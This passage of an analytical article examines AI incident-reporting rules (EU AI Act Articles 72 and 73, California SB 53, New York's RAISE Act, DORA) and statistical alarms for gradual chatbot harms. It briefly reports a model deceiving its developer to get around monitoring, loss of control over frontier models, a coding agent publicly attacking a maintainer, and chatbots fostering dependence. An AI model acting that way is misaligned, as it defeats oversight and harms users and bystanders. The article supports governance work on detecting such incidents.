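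- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the company that provides an AI system must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if somebody died. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which involves several member states. After reporting, the company must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities.

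Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
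- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

An analysis by the California Legislature describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, though an earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

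The state laws would miss most of the gradual harms that chat assistants might cause. Even thousands of users becoming delusional over several months would not count as bodily injury. Outsiders will also see little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, as shown in a copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack. The state's Office of Emergency Services must instead send the Legislature a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

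### The EU's draft guidance on "serious"

The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* after lawmakers amended the act in July 2026.

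The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction. Drift can therefore cause a serious incident, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the results listed in Article 3(49).

The draft's examples of serious harm to health include a condition that requires a hospital stay and a psychological illness that interferes with daily life. If Article 73 applied in full to the clinics' model, the patient hospitalized in June would count, but the 20 mildly harmed patients would not, even if there were 200 of them. But software that sorts patients by urgency is probably a medical device, and Article 73 requires reports on medical devices only for infringements of fundamental-rights law, since separate rules cover injuries.

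According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, the Commission proposes a similar division for other sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure. This spares companies from reporting twice, but it could spread reports of one recurring fault across several authorities.

For fundamental rights, however, the draft makes an infringement reportable only if it significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale. One example is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. Nobody can tell from a single misidentification that the errors are frequent, so somebody has to combine cases before the duty to report arises.

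*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already identified as a key issue that the "serious" threshold is hard to apply uniformly. The draft's examples help more with injuries than with harm from a system that works as designed. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but a chat assistant that encourages dependence by being agreeable may be performing as planned.

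### A duty to monitor, and the postponement

Article 72 suits gradual harm better because it applies even if no injury has occurred. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, 2024). *Chapter IX*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Providers could include a test for harmful shifts, but Article 72 doesn't require them to report every worrying result to an authority.

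The article also leaves the provider to choose the statistic, threshold and false alarm rate. Automated monitoring alone would probably miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Neither Article 72 nor Article 73 has much practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The regulation did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it is hard to see which systems they could cover before the classification rules apply, and Latvijas Banka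 also gives the later dates for incident reporting. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private company's hiring tool from 2026 could therefore get worse for years as jobs and applicants change, without its provider ever having to report an incident under Article 73.

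Most chat assistants are not high-risk systems under the act. Since August 2025, Article 55 has instead required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reporting template gives companies 15 days to report serious harm to health, "mental or physical". They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This timetable doesn't suit an ongoing condition, which may never be resolved.

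### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested which AI incidents would trigger an international response under a procedure they had designed. It asks these questions in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the event?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, for example because the use was military?
3. Does it call for action before any harm occurs, as with help to make a biological weapon, stolen model weights or a loss of control?
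4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors grade them together.
5. What type of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault that could affect other systems or countries?

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation. They were a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude Code, mass deepfakes made with Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that planted disinformation in AI training data.

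Two incidents led to an alert, which means that countries should share information or offer support. In one, the Moltbook database was exposed. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

The procedure excluded the remaining three cases. One was an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed, and another involved military targeting. The third was a school shooting. OpenAI had allegedly failed to tell the authorities beforehand about the attacker's violent conversations, but the researchers considered the AI a possible means of detection rather than a cause.

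The exercise helps find gaps in the procedure, but it can't show how accurate the procedure is. The researchers designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They included few trivial incidents, so the results don't show how often the procedure would escalate something unimportant. The ten cases also aren't independent, because the Russian influence campaign and the disinformation network share a database entry.

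### Why the Grok deepfakes reached only level 3

In the Grok case, thousands of users separately made sexualised images, some of which showed children. Each image alone scored too low to trigger escalation. The psychological harm case had the same problem, because assessors often can't tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

Both cases reached only level 3 under the scale's numerical descriptions because the main harms were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, which the descriptions didn't cover. Assessors therefore had to use categories designed for other harms. On the similar MIT FutureTech scale, for example, physical harm stays at level 3 until 100 people have died.

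Gomez and colleagues got a different result when they graded all the images as one incident with a common cause. They grouped the harmful chatbot conversations in the same way. Both cases then passed the severity test and led to escalation.

The new grades still relied on judgement. The common cause is much clearer for the deepfakes, which came from one product. The psychological harm involved several companies' chatbots, whose users may have been harmed for different reasons.

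EU lawmakers have since banned certain systems that make sexual deepfakes, so authorities won't have to decide how many images make a serious incident. From 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act prohibits a company from offering a system intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A ban is less suitable for emotional conversations with chatbots, because the same product may help one user and harm another.

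### Checking the claims about the laws

Gomez and colleagues argue that the AI Act and SB 53 will miss harms that accumulate. They are largely right, but some of their descriptions of the laws are wrong.

The AI Act can consider some incidents together. Its definition of a widespread infringement includes unlawful conduct by one operator that occurs at the same time in at least three member states, has common features and harms people's collective interests. But under the European Commission's narrow interpretation, the infringement must already qualify as a serious incident, so the rule shortens the reporting deadline but does not make a group of minor events reportable.

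The draft guidance does require some grouping for fundamental rights, through its large-scale test. A footnote adds that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale of the harm, which might help in other categories. Neither passage explains how to combine injuries, so the criticism still applies to health.

The draft guidance's example of a hospital stay gives developers a measurable threshold for serious harm to health, which Gomez and colleagues also say is missing. But the threshold is hard to apply in practice because a chatbot's developer rarely learns that a user has gone to hospital.

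SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk using thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, but these thresholds don't apply to every critical safety incident. For example, a developer must report losing control of a frontier model if one person is injured as a result.

Gomez and colleagues say that the theft of model weights counts as an incident if it leads to property damage, but the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote requires death or bodily injury. The discrepancy may arise because Gomez and colleagues cite section 1107, which begins the Labor Code chapter on reports by employees, while the rules for developers are in the Business and Professions Code. Gomez and colleagues are right that the clause on deception is the only one that requires no harm.

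They also wrongly apply OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together, when it covers only psychosis and mania.

### Combining incidents with one root cause

The EU already requires financial firms to combine small incidents. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to report major failures of their computer systems. Gomez and colleagues list several thresholds, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and a cost above €100,000.

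Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, incidents that are individually too small to report count as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms must check for this every month.

Suppose a software fault locks 40,000 of a bank's clients out of their accounts in March, another 35,000 in May and another 30,000 in June. Each failure is below the client threshold, but the combined total of 105,000 exceeds it.

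Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem for AI whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. DORA shows that a law can settle this with a definition. A similar rule for AI would group the 12 school-bus passes that Waymo linked to a faulty calculation, but would leave out the one that followed a remote worker's wrong answer.

Grouping 12 passes that injured no one would still not make them reportable under a threshold based on injuries, because the total would be zero. DORA's method works because clients and costs add up across incidents. A law would also have to count dangerous events, such as passes with a child in the road.

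### An alarm on abnormal change

Ongoing harm is harder to group because much of it is never recorded as an event. It also creates a problem for the procedure that Gomez and colleagues designed. Psychological harm from chatbots is always present in many countries, so it always meets the cross-border criteria. Authorities would make escalation meaningless if they escalated this harm permanently, but they would ignore a serious risk if they never did.

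Gomez and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally. Financial firms monitor fraud similarly, by comparing losses with a baseline and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to define the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable.

For AI, Gomez and colleagues would first standardise the categories of harm, because Anthropic measures disempowerment potential while OpenAI measures signs of distress. Companies would then monitor these categories continuously before anyone set tolerances. The researchers warn that reliable baselines will require sustained data collection, probably across several companies.

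Suppose a company checks a new random sample of 1,000,000 users every week, and its classifier normally flags 0.07% of them for signs of psychosis or mania. It expects 700 cases. If the users are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0007 \times 0.9993} \approx 26.4$$

A limit three standard deviations above the baseline is therefore about 779 cases. If the underlying rate stayed the same, the count would exceed this limit less than once a decade on average.

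If the company installs a new classifier that flags 12% more users, the expected count would rise to 784 and the alarm would sound in slightly more than half of all weeks, even though no users are worse off. A classifier that flags 10% fewer could do more damage, because it would hide a real rise of 11% by keeping the expected count at about 699. Regrading stored conversations with each new classifier would reveal both errors.

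Gradual harm also makes it hard to decide when to update the baseline. Suppose the true rate rises by 1% a week. With a fixed baseline, the expected count passes 779 after 11 weeks. If the company resets the baseline to the current rate every four weeks, the expected count never gets more than about 4% above the baseline, and an alarm in any given week is unlikely, even though the rate would be 68% higher after a year.

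The rise needed to cross a limit of three standard deviations also depends on the size of the sample. The count would have to rise by about 36% with 100,000 users, but by only 0.4% with all 800 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Standard deviations therefore help a company distinguish a real change from chance, but somebody still has to decide how large a change requires action.

### Who sets the tolerance

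Gomez and colleagues warn that if companies begin monitoring without agreed categories, each will in effect set its own baseline. Companies have the data needed to choose a realistic limit, but they also have an incentive to choose a lenient one. A regulator could define the categories, approve each limit, and require companies to publish the baseline and every change to the classifier. It would need access to samples of the underlying data to check each company's baseline.

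A more basic objection is that setting a tolerance treats the existing level of harm as acceptable. If ChatGPT steadily worsens the condition of some of the 0.07% of users in OpenAI's estimate, an alarm triggered by abnormal change will never go off. The comparison with fraud is weak here because a company can't undo a psychotic episode the way a bank can refund a customer's money.

Current reporting laws don't solve this problem either, since they don't require companies to count most of these harms. The objection is still a good reason not to rely on change alone. A regulator could lower the limit every year, so that a company would eventually breach it if its count didn't fall. With a cut of 10% a year, the limit of 779 would fall to 701 after one year and 631 after two, so an unchanged count of 700 would exceed it after the second cut. The regulator could also set an absolute limit on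 how often an assistant gives dangerous replies to users in crisis, and keep requiring individual reports of deaths and serious injuries.
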